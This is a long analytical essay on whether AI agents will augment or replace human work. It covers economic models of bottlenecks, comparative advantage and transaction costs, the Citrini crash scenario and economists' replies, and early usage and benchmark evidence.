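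But a limit on speed does not guarantee anyone a job. Suppose the ten-day process took ten days of one person's work and now takes two. If customers buy five times as much, the firm needs as many people as before. If they buy three times as much, it needs 40% fewer. Narayanan expects demand to grow a lot in many fields. Cash machines, for example, made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and still needed tellers for what the machines couldn't do. How much demand grows depends on the product. People may want far more translation than they buy now, but they probably don't want far more tax returns.

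### When the quality of tasks multiplies

A worker who no longer has to do one task can do another better. The bottleneck arithmetic leaves this out because it holds the remaining work fixed. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this effect, assuming that the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the rest. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

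In a simple example, a worker has ten hours to divide between a job's two tasks. The quality of each task is the hours spent on it divided by five, and the job's output is the product of the two qualities. Working alone, she does best by spending five hours on each task, for an output of 1 × 1 = 1 (six hours and four would give 0.96). If a machine does the first task at quality 1, she can move those five hours to the second task and raise its quality to 2, which doubles the job's output to 1 × 2 = 2.

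The firm can gain from using a machine that does the first task less well than she did. If the machine's quality is 0.6, which is 40% below hers, the job still yields 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the firm breaks even at a quality of 0.5. A manager who compared the two on the first task alone would wrongly reject the machine.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation. They also think that popular indexes of jobs' "exposure" to AI overstate how many people will lose their jobs, because the indexes add up tasks as if each were separate. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that exposure was never meant to measure job losses. A task counts as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it.

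The result in the example reverses when a machine learns the second task. Suppose machines cost nothing and each unit of output is worth $100. A firm would pay the worker at most the difference between what the job yields with her and without her.

| Machines available | Value with the worker | Value without her | Most the firm would pay her |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| First task, quality 1 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
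| Both tasks, second at quality 1 | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| Both tasks, second at quality 1.8 | $200 | $180 | $20 |
| Both tasks, second at quality 2 | $200 | $200 | $0 |

Her position is strongest just before the second machine arrives. Even then, she might not get the full $200, since others may be able to do the same task for less. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a post on an economics blog, cites the paper as further evidence that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. The model cannot support that conclusion, because its result about labour income concerns partial automation.

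A person can also lose a task that she still does better than the machine. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps and finds that firms may give AI a run of neighbouring steps, including some that people do better. Suppose an agent does the first and third steps of a job. The second step would cost $6 if the agent did it and $4 if a person did, but the person would need another $3 worth of time to read the agent's work and pass the job back. Using the person would therefore cost $7, so the firm saves a dollar by leaving her out. The paper finds that AI is indeed more likely to do a step when it also does the steps on either side. This fits the model, but it could also happen because neighbouring steps resemble each other.

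### Weak links in a whole economy

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the bottleneck argument to economic growth in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such tasks weak links, and thinks the large gains from AI will not come until machines can do the vast majority of them.

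Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. Their model depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of one task cannot replace another entirely. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, while the output of every other task stays the same. GDP is then multiplied by

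(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would therefore raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that machines become infinitely good at all cognitive work, which they assume is a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, GDP would rise by about 18%.

That figure is very sensitive to σ. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 GDP more than triples. The calculation also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which assumes that displaced office workers do no other work. In the O-ring example, the whole gain came from moving the worker's hours to her other task. If all the displaced people moved into the remaining work and were as productive as those already there, GDP would rise by nearly 80% even with σ at 0.3. Most accountants who became electricians would be less productive than that in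 their first year, so the gain with σ at 0.3 would presumably fall between the original figure and 80%.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation and growth would reinforce each other. If machines keep improving as they have across US business since 1950, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030. In the model, incomes then become infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

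If people remain essential for 3% of tasks, everything else becomes so cheap that spending shifts towards that 3%, and labour's share of income eventually approaches 100%. If machines can eventually do every task, labour's share falls to zero. In the slower simulation, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from the growth figures which was coming.

The historical data behind the simulations are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in US business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half the rate they got from ChatGPT, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

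The obvious reply to the weak-link argument is that firms can automate the weak links too. They have a strong incentive to, because a bottleneck task is scarce and therefore expensive, so whoever automates it earns the most. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital flows disproportionately to the tasks with the least data, and the economy ends up fully automated even though its tasks complement one another, as in Jones and Tonetti. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger theahura describes how firms might do this in practice, by paying enough people to be recorded doing the job and then training the next model on the recordings.

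The formal result requires machines to keep improving without limit at every task as data accumulate, and the two sides disagree about whether they will. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades include calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Negotiation looks the least safe from automation, since agents have already haggled over a broken folding bike, although that was not a delicate deal.

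### Slow adoption, and people who steer

Even if agents could do all this work, firms might take a long time to let them. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else in the building, which gained them little. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, when firms had redesigned factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need changes on the same scale. They also warn against measuring use by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI,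 but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, and hospitals have good reason to be slow. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

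Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as agents take over more tasks, a growing share of people's jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, which would include checking agents' work. Narayanan compares the change to the move from rowing boats to ships with engines. Ships no longer need rowers, but a modern ship has dozens of specialised roles for deciding where it goes and how. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will mostly bring about this shift in jobs by itself, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

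The comparison does not show how many people would be needed. A crane operator controls the crane, but one operator does the lifting that once employed a gang of porters. Narayanan answers that demand grows. He says employment in software has risen roughly 10,000-fold since the days of machine code, through several waves of tools that each made programmers nearly ten times as productive. But people still had to direct all those tools, and theahura sees no reason why AI could not also manage other AIs.

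Narayanan thinks AI will long remain weaker at work whose results nobody can easily check, such as creative work. In July 2026 he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great moments of scientific invention. Two months later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He could fairly answer that a computer can check a proof, so this is the kind of work he expects AI to do well. But some of the work he was describing turned out to be checkable, and the same may be true of other work thought to need people.

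The electricity precedent is better evidence that the process will be slow than of where it will end. It may be a poor guide even to the delay, because a new firm can organise itself around agents from the start, with no old factory to rebuild. In the October 2026 update to *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI can develop towards augmentation or full automation, and that too much research now aims at full automation. If they are right, augmentation depends partly on people choosing it, against the commercial incentives the paper describes.

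### Growth that does not depend on human work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which the supply of human labor does not limit growth. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that some finite amount of computing can reproduce every kind of human work, including physical work with the help of machines, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

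He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottlenecks probably include producing energy and advancing science, while hospitality and the arts are probably supplementary, since people could value them highly without growth depending on them. In the model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, and only supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

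People can still earn a living in this economy, but their wages depend on how much computing their work saves. Suppose it would take 100 units of computing to reproduce everything that people do. When the economy has 100 units of its own, people receive half of all income. When it has 9,900 units, their pay is the same but makes up only 1% of income. Labour's share approaches zero as computing, and output with it, continues to grow.

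Restrepo also shows that total wages would be no lower than before such AI existed, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they could earn more there than in the AI economy, that economy would not have been using them efficiently in the first place. This result holds for workers as a whole, but a particular group can lose a great deal. When firms automate the last task that requires a certain skill, pay for that skill falls to the cost of the computing that replaces it. The drop is sudden if computing is plentiful and only the technical knowledge is missing, because firms automate the task as soon as they learn how. If firms know how but computing is scarce, they wait until there is enough of it to make automation worthwhile, and pay adjusts gradually.

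The guarantee also requires that computing and human skill be the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would need land and energy, and so would data centres. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would help to expand the supply of both. He adds that the total of wages and rents would still rise, though that would not necessarily help people who pay rent.

His result is a fairly direct answer to the O-ring and weak-link models, but it does not refute them, because he assumes that machines can do everything and those models describe the period before machines can.

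### What comparative advantage guarantees

Another argument that people will stay in work rests on comparative advantage, the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a cluster of chips can write ten reports or answer 100 customers in an hour, while a person can write one report or answer 40 customers. The chips are better at both, but each report they write means ten fewer customers answered, while each report the person writes means 40 fewer. So while chips are scarce, it makes sense for the chips to write the reports and the person to answer the customers.

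Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the extreme case in which AI is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Even then, the AI would have better uses for some of its time, and people might have something to offer.

The principle implies that people will still have work, but it doesn't determine their pay. In 24 minutes, the chips could answer the 40 customers that a person answers in an hour. If an hour on the chips costs $7.50, those 24 minutes cost $3, so no employer who can rent chips will pay a person much more than $3 an hour for the same work.

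Restrepo adds that this division of labour would not last. If only people answered customers, the number of answers would stay fixed while the number of reports kept growing, and an economy that needed both would soon have far too many reports. Some chips would therefore start answering customers, and their cost would set the price of an answer, whoever gave it.

In his model, pay could fall that far for customer-service staff but not for everyone at once, unless people were already that poor. Otherwise, people would do better by working for one another, as they do now. If land is scarce, they may lose that option, because someone earning $3 an hour cannot outbid a data-centre operator for land.

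### Work that buyers or the law reserve for people

Some work may stay human because people want a person to do it. In his account of *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Clark mentions artisanal work, which people value because a human made it rather than for any particular skill. Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as it seems. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, never tires and knows its patient perfectly, and asks who would insist on a human one. He also asks whether parents would refuse a better diagnosis for their sick child because it lacked "the human touch".

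Those examples support his side, because patients and parents mainly want to get well. His case is weaker for a football match or a child's school play, where the audience comes to see the people themselves. Computing cannot replace those people, so its cost does not limit the price of what they do. This contradicts Restrepo's first assumption, and the effect could be large. If output grew a hundredfold and buyers spent 5% of their income on work that had to come from people, those people would share five times as much as the whole economy produces today.

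However, any estimate of how much buyers would spend is a guess. Most buyers would need income from owning computing or from other people with such jobs. The money might also go to very few people, as it does in professional sport, so high total spending would not necessarily mean that many people find work.

The law can reserve work for people even when buyers would accept a machine. Narayanan notes that regulation often forbids useful applications of AI outright, in many cases for good reasons, and expects governments will have to change some of it before adoption can spread. Laws that reserve work for people may protect fewer jobs than they appear to. Suppose an agent takes over a consultation that takes a doctor 20 minutes, and the law requires a doctor to approve the result. If approval takes two minutes, one doctor can handle as many consultations as ten did before. A law that required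 a doctor to conduct the whole consultation would protect all ten jobs, but patients would face higher fees or longer waits.

### How long the bottlenecks might last

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, sharply brought forward its forecasts of when machines could do everything. All the update's contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the contributor with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

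Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Whether that continues also depends on bottlenecks. Clark describes one possible future in which AI systems build their successors without people, and another in which AI research is an O-ring process. In the second, some parts of the work stay hard for AI, researchers concentrate on them, and progress is slower. He does not claim to know which is more likely.

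Economists tend to expect much less growth than AI optimists do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor, responding to a talk by Jones in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mostly because automation would come earlier than Jones supposes. The fastest of Jones's scenarios that the post discusses reaches 13%. Narayanan expects the reorganisation of work to take a couple of decades and says it has hardly begun, even in software.

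Some of these forecasts are compatible because they are about different events. The AI Futures Project mainly forecasts what AI will be able to do, while Narayanan forecasts when firms will have reorganized to use it. Suppose AI could do virtually every task by 2028 and firms then took 20 years to adapt. Somebody who is 45 now could spend the rest of their career on bottleneck tasks, while somebody who is 22 would be 44 when those tasks ran out. Neither could count on having that long, though, because in Restrepo's model a person's pay falls when machines take over the last task that needs their skill, which may happen long before the rest of the economy has adapted.

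## Would agents take over existing trade or create trade that did not happen before?

The bottleneck models are about the parts of today's production that agents can't take over. Another argument for augmentation is about deals that nobody makes today because they are too much trouble to arrange. If agents could arrange them easily, trade might grow without anyone losing a job, and the people who cook, drive or build for the new customers would have more work.

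### Deals that are too much trouble

Economists call the effort of arranging a deal its transaction costs. These include finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and making sure both sides keep to them. Shahidi and colleagues, who take the idea from the economist Ronald Coase, point out that agents may be able to do these tasks very cheaply.

Suppose an office would pay up to $300 for a lunch for twelve people, several of them with allergies, and a caterer could make and deliver it for $270. The two sides would gain $30 between them, but working out the menu by email takes $40 of staff time, so the caterer turns such orders down. If two agents settle the menu for $1, the lunch goes ahead, and most of the $270 goes to cooks, drivers and food suppliers. But the caterer's agent would also take over the quoting for weddings, which the caterer's staff do now because those orders are large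 enough to cover the cost, and the staff would lose that work.

If the cost of arranging a deal falls from $40 to $1, the new deals are those that bring the two sides a combined gain of between $1 and $40. Deals with larger gains were already happening, and for those the agent mainly replaces whoever used to arrange them. Each new deal therefore adds at most $39 after the $1 cost, so the new trade will matter to the economy only if there are very many such deals.

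Two simpler cases separate new trade from substitution. In the first, a customer is owed a $20 refund but doesn't claim it because that would take an hour. An agent claims it for 50 cents, and no worker loses a job because nobody was doing that work before. In the second, a traveller who pays a broker $50 to book a trip switches to an agent that charges $1. He takes the same trip and saves $49, while the broker loses $50.

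The lunch is a stronger example of the benefits of agents than the refund. The customer's $20 comes from the seller, so together they are 50 cents poorer than if she had not claimed it. Any wider benefit comes later, if sellers who expect claims take more care.

### Bargaining over a street

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the most hopeful version of the argument. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay considers harms that people do to others without paying for them, such as noise and exhaust fumes. Coase argued that the people affected could settle such conflicts themselves if bargaining took little time or money. Krier says governments regulate instead because thousands of residents and drivers can't negotiate with one another.

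Agents might be able to. In one of his examples, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child broadcasts a high price for diesel lorries to enter its street. A delivery lorry's agent compares the price with the $3 cost of a detour. If the residents want $2, the lorry pays and drives through, and if they want $5, it goes round. When a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero. A ban on lorries would apply regardless of what the detour cost, what the residents would accept or whether there was an emergency.

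In a research programme for the British funding agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs. Agents have so far paid one another only tiny sums, which don't confirm this claim.

Even if agents make bargaining easy, people can still demand too much. Krier considers a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner nearby, any of whom could hold out for an absurd sum. He proposes that the homeowners' agents pool their minimum prices and make one offer, with everyone receiving the same price, so that nobody gains by exaggerating.

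This doesn't always work. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000, and the project is worth $120,000 to the developer. Their minimums add up to $90,000, so everyone could gain. But if all three must get the same price, the third homeowner's minimum brings the total to at least $180,000, and the project fails. If each homeowner instead receives the price they name, each has a reason to inflate it. Krier would also charge people a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim. The fee discourages bluffing, but it also penalises the family that minds the most, even if its price is honest.

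Someone also has to decide who starts with which rights. The lorry's operator pays the residents if they have a right to clean air, but they pay the operator if lorries have a right to use the road. Krier accepts that this choice makes some people richer than others, and that a poor farmer may accept a low price for the right to pollute his land because he needs the cash. He leaves the choice to existing law and democratic politics, and the courts would still have to enforce the deals.

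### Paying to argue

The refund looks worse if the seller has an agent too. Suppose the customer's agent spends x dollars on her case, the seller's agent spends y, and her chance of winning is x / (x + y). Her expected gain is then

20x / (x + y) − x.

The seller faces the same calculation in reverse, and once each side spends $5, neither can gain by spending more or less. If the customer spent $6, her chance would rise from 50% to about 55%, which is worth only 91 cents, less than the extra dollar. She therefore expects to gain $5, half of the $20 minus her costs, while the seller expects to lose $15. The $10 difference is spent on arguing, which produces nothing. Cheaper computing does not help in this model, because each side still spends $5 and gets more argument for it.

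Both sides would prefer to settle for anything between $5 and $15, and well-designed agents might do so at once. A seller with a million customers may still prefer to fight, to discourage future claims. A rule requiring automatic payment whenever the tracking record showed a late parcel would leave much less to argue about. How much real agents would waste on such disputes is unknown, but debt collection, insurance claims and tax appeals could lead to the same kind of dispute.

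Requests that take little effort to make can also overwhelm the people who receive them. Shahidi and colleagues note that many employers already report several times as many job applications as in previous years, because AI has made applications easy to write. If an employer spends two minutes on each application, 100 of them take a little over three hours and 1,000 take more than 33. The applicants gain nothing as a group, since there is still only one job, and the employer can no longer tell as easily who really wants it. A reader commenting on Krier's essay objected that some transaction costs are useful because only people who care will bear them. The reader added that AI interviewers might help with the matching, but that this would lead to an arms race with no obvious winner.

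Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees or limits. At $1 per application, a serious applicant would pay $20 to apply for twenty jobs, and somebody whose agent applied for 5,000 would pay $5,000. Fees like this bring back part of the cost that agents removed. The caterer's lunch would still be worth selling with a $1 fee, but two cents' worth of data would not.

### What platforms would lose

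Many companies make money from transaction costs. In 2025, Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research examined these companies' prospects in another paper called *The Agentic Economy*. They imagine that every consumer has an assistant agent and every business has a service agent. Platforms such as Amazon, Expedia and OpenTable bring buyers and sellers together partly by making both sides use standard forms. Agents that can discuss a request in ordinary language don't need the forms, so in principle they could find each other without the platform.

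Rothschild and colleagues acknowledge that platforms also check sellers, settle disputes and offer insurance. Because an agent can switch to a rival platform with very little effort, they expect agents to put pressure on platforms' profits, but not necessarily to eliminate the platforms.

Agents also need permission to talk to each other. Rothschild and colleagues contrast an open "web of agents", where any agent can deal with any other, with "walled gardens", where one company decides which agents may meet. Meta's first service agents for businesses, launched in March 2025, worked only for people on its own platforms. A walled garden can keep out fraudulent sellers, but its owner can also sell the top places in the rankings, much as search engines sell advertisements.

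Platforms have responded differently to outside agents. Amazon sued to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store. MBI Deep Dives' *Solving the "DoorDash Problem"* quotes Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on what he would charge an outside agent that brought him customers: "Initially, I charge you zero". He could still introduce a fee later.

Some fees have also survived cheap technology that looked certain to remove them. In *Contra Citrini7*, Loeber describes buying a house in a deal that required him to have an estate agent, who earned about $50,000 for around ten hours of paperwork and coordination that Loeber says he could have done himself. People have predicted the end of estate agents for twenty years, and he attributes their survival to inertia and rules that protect the trade. Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists expected the internet to push different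 shops' prices for the same goods together, but sellers found new ways to make their prices hard to compare. AI agents may be better at seeing through such tricks, but sellers will presumably invent others aimed at agents.

### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), the main text of "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", supposes that these defences fail. It is written for investors and describes itself as a scenario rather than a prediction. The scenario begins when coding agents become good enough for companies to build software they used to rent. Software suppliers have to cut their prices, and because they charge per user, they lose more revenue when their customers lay off staff. So they lay off staff themselves and spend part of the savings on AI. A typical company in the scenario cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million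 to $70 million and raises its annual spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million.

Shopping agents then take income away from intermediaries. They cancel forgotten subscriptions, look for cheaper insurance every year and arrange holidays without a booking site. The usual commission for a home buyer's real estate agent falls from 2.5–3% to under 1%. New delivery apps pass nearly the whole fee to the driver, and DoorDash loses its advantage because shopping agents don't open one particular app out of habit. When agents begin to trade with each other, they avoid card fees of 2–3% by paying in stablecoins.

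The lost income then reduces demand. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and people like her push down existing drivers' pay. The best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending, so sales fall more when they lose their jobs than when other workers do. Companies with falling sales cut more staff and buy more AI, and in the memo this loop has "no natural brake."

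Finally the trouble spreads to lenders. Software companies default on loans that life insurers funded with households' savings, and banks begin to doubt mortgages that were sound when they made them. The government collects less tax just as more people need its support, and politicians argue about what to do.

The memo treats two kinds of loss as one, though they affect demand differently. When an agent replaces the $50 broker, the traveller has $49 more to spend. Barro makes this point in *Good Things Are Good* with two married nurses who keep their jobs. They pay less for insurance, holidays and their next house, so they can renovate the kitchen or send their children to summer camp for longer, which gives work to builders and camp staff. This convincingly answers the part of the story about intermediaries. The broker loses income, but total demand falls only if travellers hoard what they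 save.

The money a company saves on wages by using AI agents reaches customers only if competition forces the company to lower its prices. Otherwise it goes to the company's owners and AI suppliers.

### What economists replied

The memo calls the extra output "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. Albrecht (2026) argues in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that no such output exists, because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income for somebody. If labour's share of income falls from 56% to 46%, as in the memo, the owners of capital receive the difference and spend or invest it. The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) similarly argues that output cannot rise while every kind of spending falls.

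That rules out Ghost GDP but not a recession, because output and income are also equal in a slump, when both are lower. In the memo, real GDP is already shrinking by the middle of 2027, which is consistent with the accounting. The outcome depends on whether the owners' spending and investment replace what the workers no longer spend.

Albrecht points to the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies spend on data centres in the memo's own scenario. That spending would offset a fall in consumer spending only if it grew. Citadel Securities puts AI investment in 2026 at $650 billion, or about 2% of US GDP, and the memo's figure for later years is similar, at $600 billion to $800 billion a year. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so a 3% fall would remove demand worth 2.1% of GDP, and AI investment would have to double to make up for it. Other investment, exports or government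 spending could fill the gap instead.

A discussion with the economist Alex Imas on Empiricrafting lists three conditions for a collapse in demand: the people who gain income spend a smaller share of it than the people who lose it, they run out of things they want, and interest rates reach zero, so the central bank can't cut them further to encourage borrowing. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) rejects the last two. It argues that rapidly improving AI would create "incredible things you can spend your money on", and that a zero interest rate is a trap only when there is little worth investing in, which is unlikely during an AI boom.

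The same post argues that falling prices would let people buy more with the same money, so they could keep spending even after losing their jobs. But falling prices help people with savings much more than people with debts. A mortgage of $3,000 a month would have taken 20% of the product manager's old salary, and would take 80% of what she earns as a driver. Cheaper software and holidays would not reduce that payment. The memo's argument about mortgages is therefore harder to dismiss than Ghost GDP, though it still depends on very many people losing most of their income at about the same time.

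Citadel Securities also proposes a limit on automation that the memo does not include. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing than exists, so the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. In the memo, however, an agent does the product manager's work for $200 a month. At that price, computing would have to become 75 times as expensive before she could compete again.

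The scenario's speed is easier to dispute. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a poll of finance economists in which Anil Kashyap said large organisations in the scenario respond "way, way more quickly than is plausible". The poll asked whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar employees, and 61% of the answers, weighted by confidence, were "uncertain". The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, complains that without an explicit model nobody can tell why the memo's economy crashes. He considers a crash unlikely and thinks governments would know how to deal with one.

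Whether governments would act in time is partly a political judgement. Citadel Securities expects democracies to respond to mass displacement with regulation and public spending, while in the memo's scenario Congress is still arguing in June 2028. Alap Shah, who co-wrote the memo, has called for a tax on windfall gains from AI, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). In a July 2026 statement reported by Fortune (2026), a group of economists also urged governments and technology companies to start building the necessary institutions now, while acknowledging how uncertain the size and timing of the effects are.

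### Who receives the income?

The broker's $50 can end up in very different places, depending on who controls the agent that replaces her.

| How the traveller books | Traveller pays | Broker receives | Agent's supplier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the broker | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Through one of many competing agents | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Through the only agent that the booking site admits | $45 | $0 | $45 |

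The last two rows involve the same technology and the same trip. Barro's example of the nurses assumes that agents compete, and he argues that people would hardly adopt AI so eagerly if it didn't save them money. But the traveller in the last row also adopts the agent eagerly, to save $5, while the agent's supplier collects most of what the broker used to earn.

Krier relies on competition to keep agents cheap and loyal, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. That may not be true of agents that bargain. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent's performance could depend on how much computing its owner pays for, and in Anthropic's staff marketplace the stronger model got better prices without the losers noticing. In the refund dispute, a seller whose agent gets twice as much out of every dollar would win two out of three cases. Krier would give poorer people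 "agent vouchers", public credits for computing, to use for needs such as legal representation and healthcare choices.

Vouchers would help people as customers and citizens but would not replace a salary. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* begins with an island where 100 workers and 10 capital owners live on fish and coconuts. Suppose the islanders catch 1,100 fish a day, ten each, and the owners then buy machines that could catch 2,200. If everyone had an equal share in the machines, each person could have 20 fish. If the owners keep the machines for themselves and no longer need workers, the workers have nothing to buy fish with. If the owners want only 30 fish each, the machines will catch 300, and the island's output will have fallen from 1,100 even though its technology has improved.

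The owners might also want yachts, and the workers could fish for themselves if they still had boats and access to the water. But even if agents could arrange any trade on the island for free, they would not help a worker who had nothing to sell. That worker would need a share in the machines or the income from them. In the scenario in Citrini's memo, Congress has not passed a bill that would give the public a claim on the returns from AI infrastructure and pay households a dividend.

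## What do jobs and output show so far?

If agents were already leaving people with nothing to sell, the effects should show up in how people use AI, how much they produce and whom firms employ. Researchers have measured all three, mainly in the United States and for software and office work. Their results can look contradictory, partly because the same change can augment one person's work and substitute for another's.

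Suppose a software company has ten engineers, AI doubles what each of them can do, and customers want 60% more software. The company would have hired six more engineers without AI, but now it hires nobody and lays nobody off. A researcher who studied the ten engineers would find augmentation but miss the six people who might have joined them and are looking for work elsewhere, because the company has no record of them.

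### Thirteen rounds or one prompt

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into augmentation and automation. A conversation counts as augmentation if the user learns something, works through a task in several rounds or gets feedback, and as automation if the user delegates the task to Claude.

In September 2025, Anthropic classed about half of the conversations on its Claude.ai website as automation. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its API, the figure was 77%. Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise in January with data from November 2025 and found that augmentation had grown to just over half of conversations on the website, while automation still dominated API use.

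This small shift could have happened without people delegating less. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, coding was moving from the website to the API by February 2026, partly because more people were using Claude Code. Suppose a website has 100 conversations, half automation and half augmentation, and 20 of the automated ones move to a coding agent. Augmentation's share on the website then rises from 50% to 62.5%, although nobody is delegating less.

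Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use Claude. It rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two thirds of the difference arises because people leave more to Claude on the same kind of task when they use Claude Code. A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

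Neither label suits the person who writes that single prompt. A developer who starts twenty agents in a day, throws away half their work and combines the rest has automated every session, but she may be producing far more than before and earning more for it. Somebody who spends 13 rounds on a press release may have stopped paying a copywriter. The index describes how a person works with Claude, but it doesn't measure whether anyone's work has gained or lost value as a result.

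The June edition contains weak evidence of augmentation in the economic sense. In work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude writes 1.34 times as much per reply as in conversations about tasks from the worst-paid third, and users take 1.53 times as many turns. People therefore seem to stay involved in the most valuable work. But the comparison covers only chat and Cowork, leaving out the product in which people delegate most.

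Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their use of Claude. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, while people early in their careers worried most about losing their jobs. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. A survey of active users is also likely to miss many people whose work AI has already replaced.

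### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete a whole paid job, such as an architecture, animation, data analysis or web app project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good.

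When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. Stronger models have come out since then. Part of the improvement came from better software around the models, so the scores may overstate how much the models themselves improved.

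A success rate of 16% could already save a client money. The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Suppose an agent's attempt costs $20 and judging the result takes $30 worth of the client's time. A client who tries the agent first and pays a freelancer when it fails would spend about $553 per project on average, compared with $600 for using only freelancers. At the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, the same approach would have cost $635. The saving depends on whether the client can recognise good work and has time for a failed attempt.

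Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could do all the work of a digital profession. A freelance architect, for example, also has to find clients, work out what they want and respond when they change their minds.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, compares the growth of AI's capabilities with the growth of people's comparative advantage. The index can measure only the first, because its list of projects is fixed. It can show AI catching up with people on old kinds of work, but not people moving into new kinds.

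### A company that doubled its code

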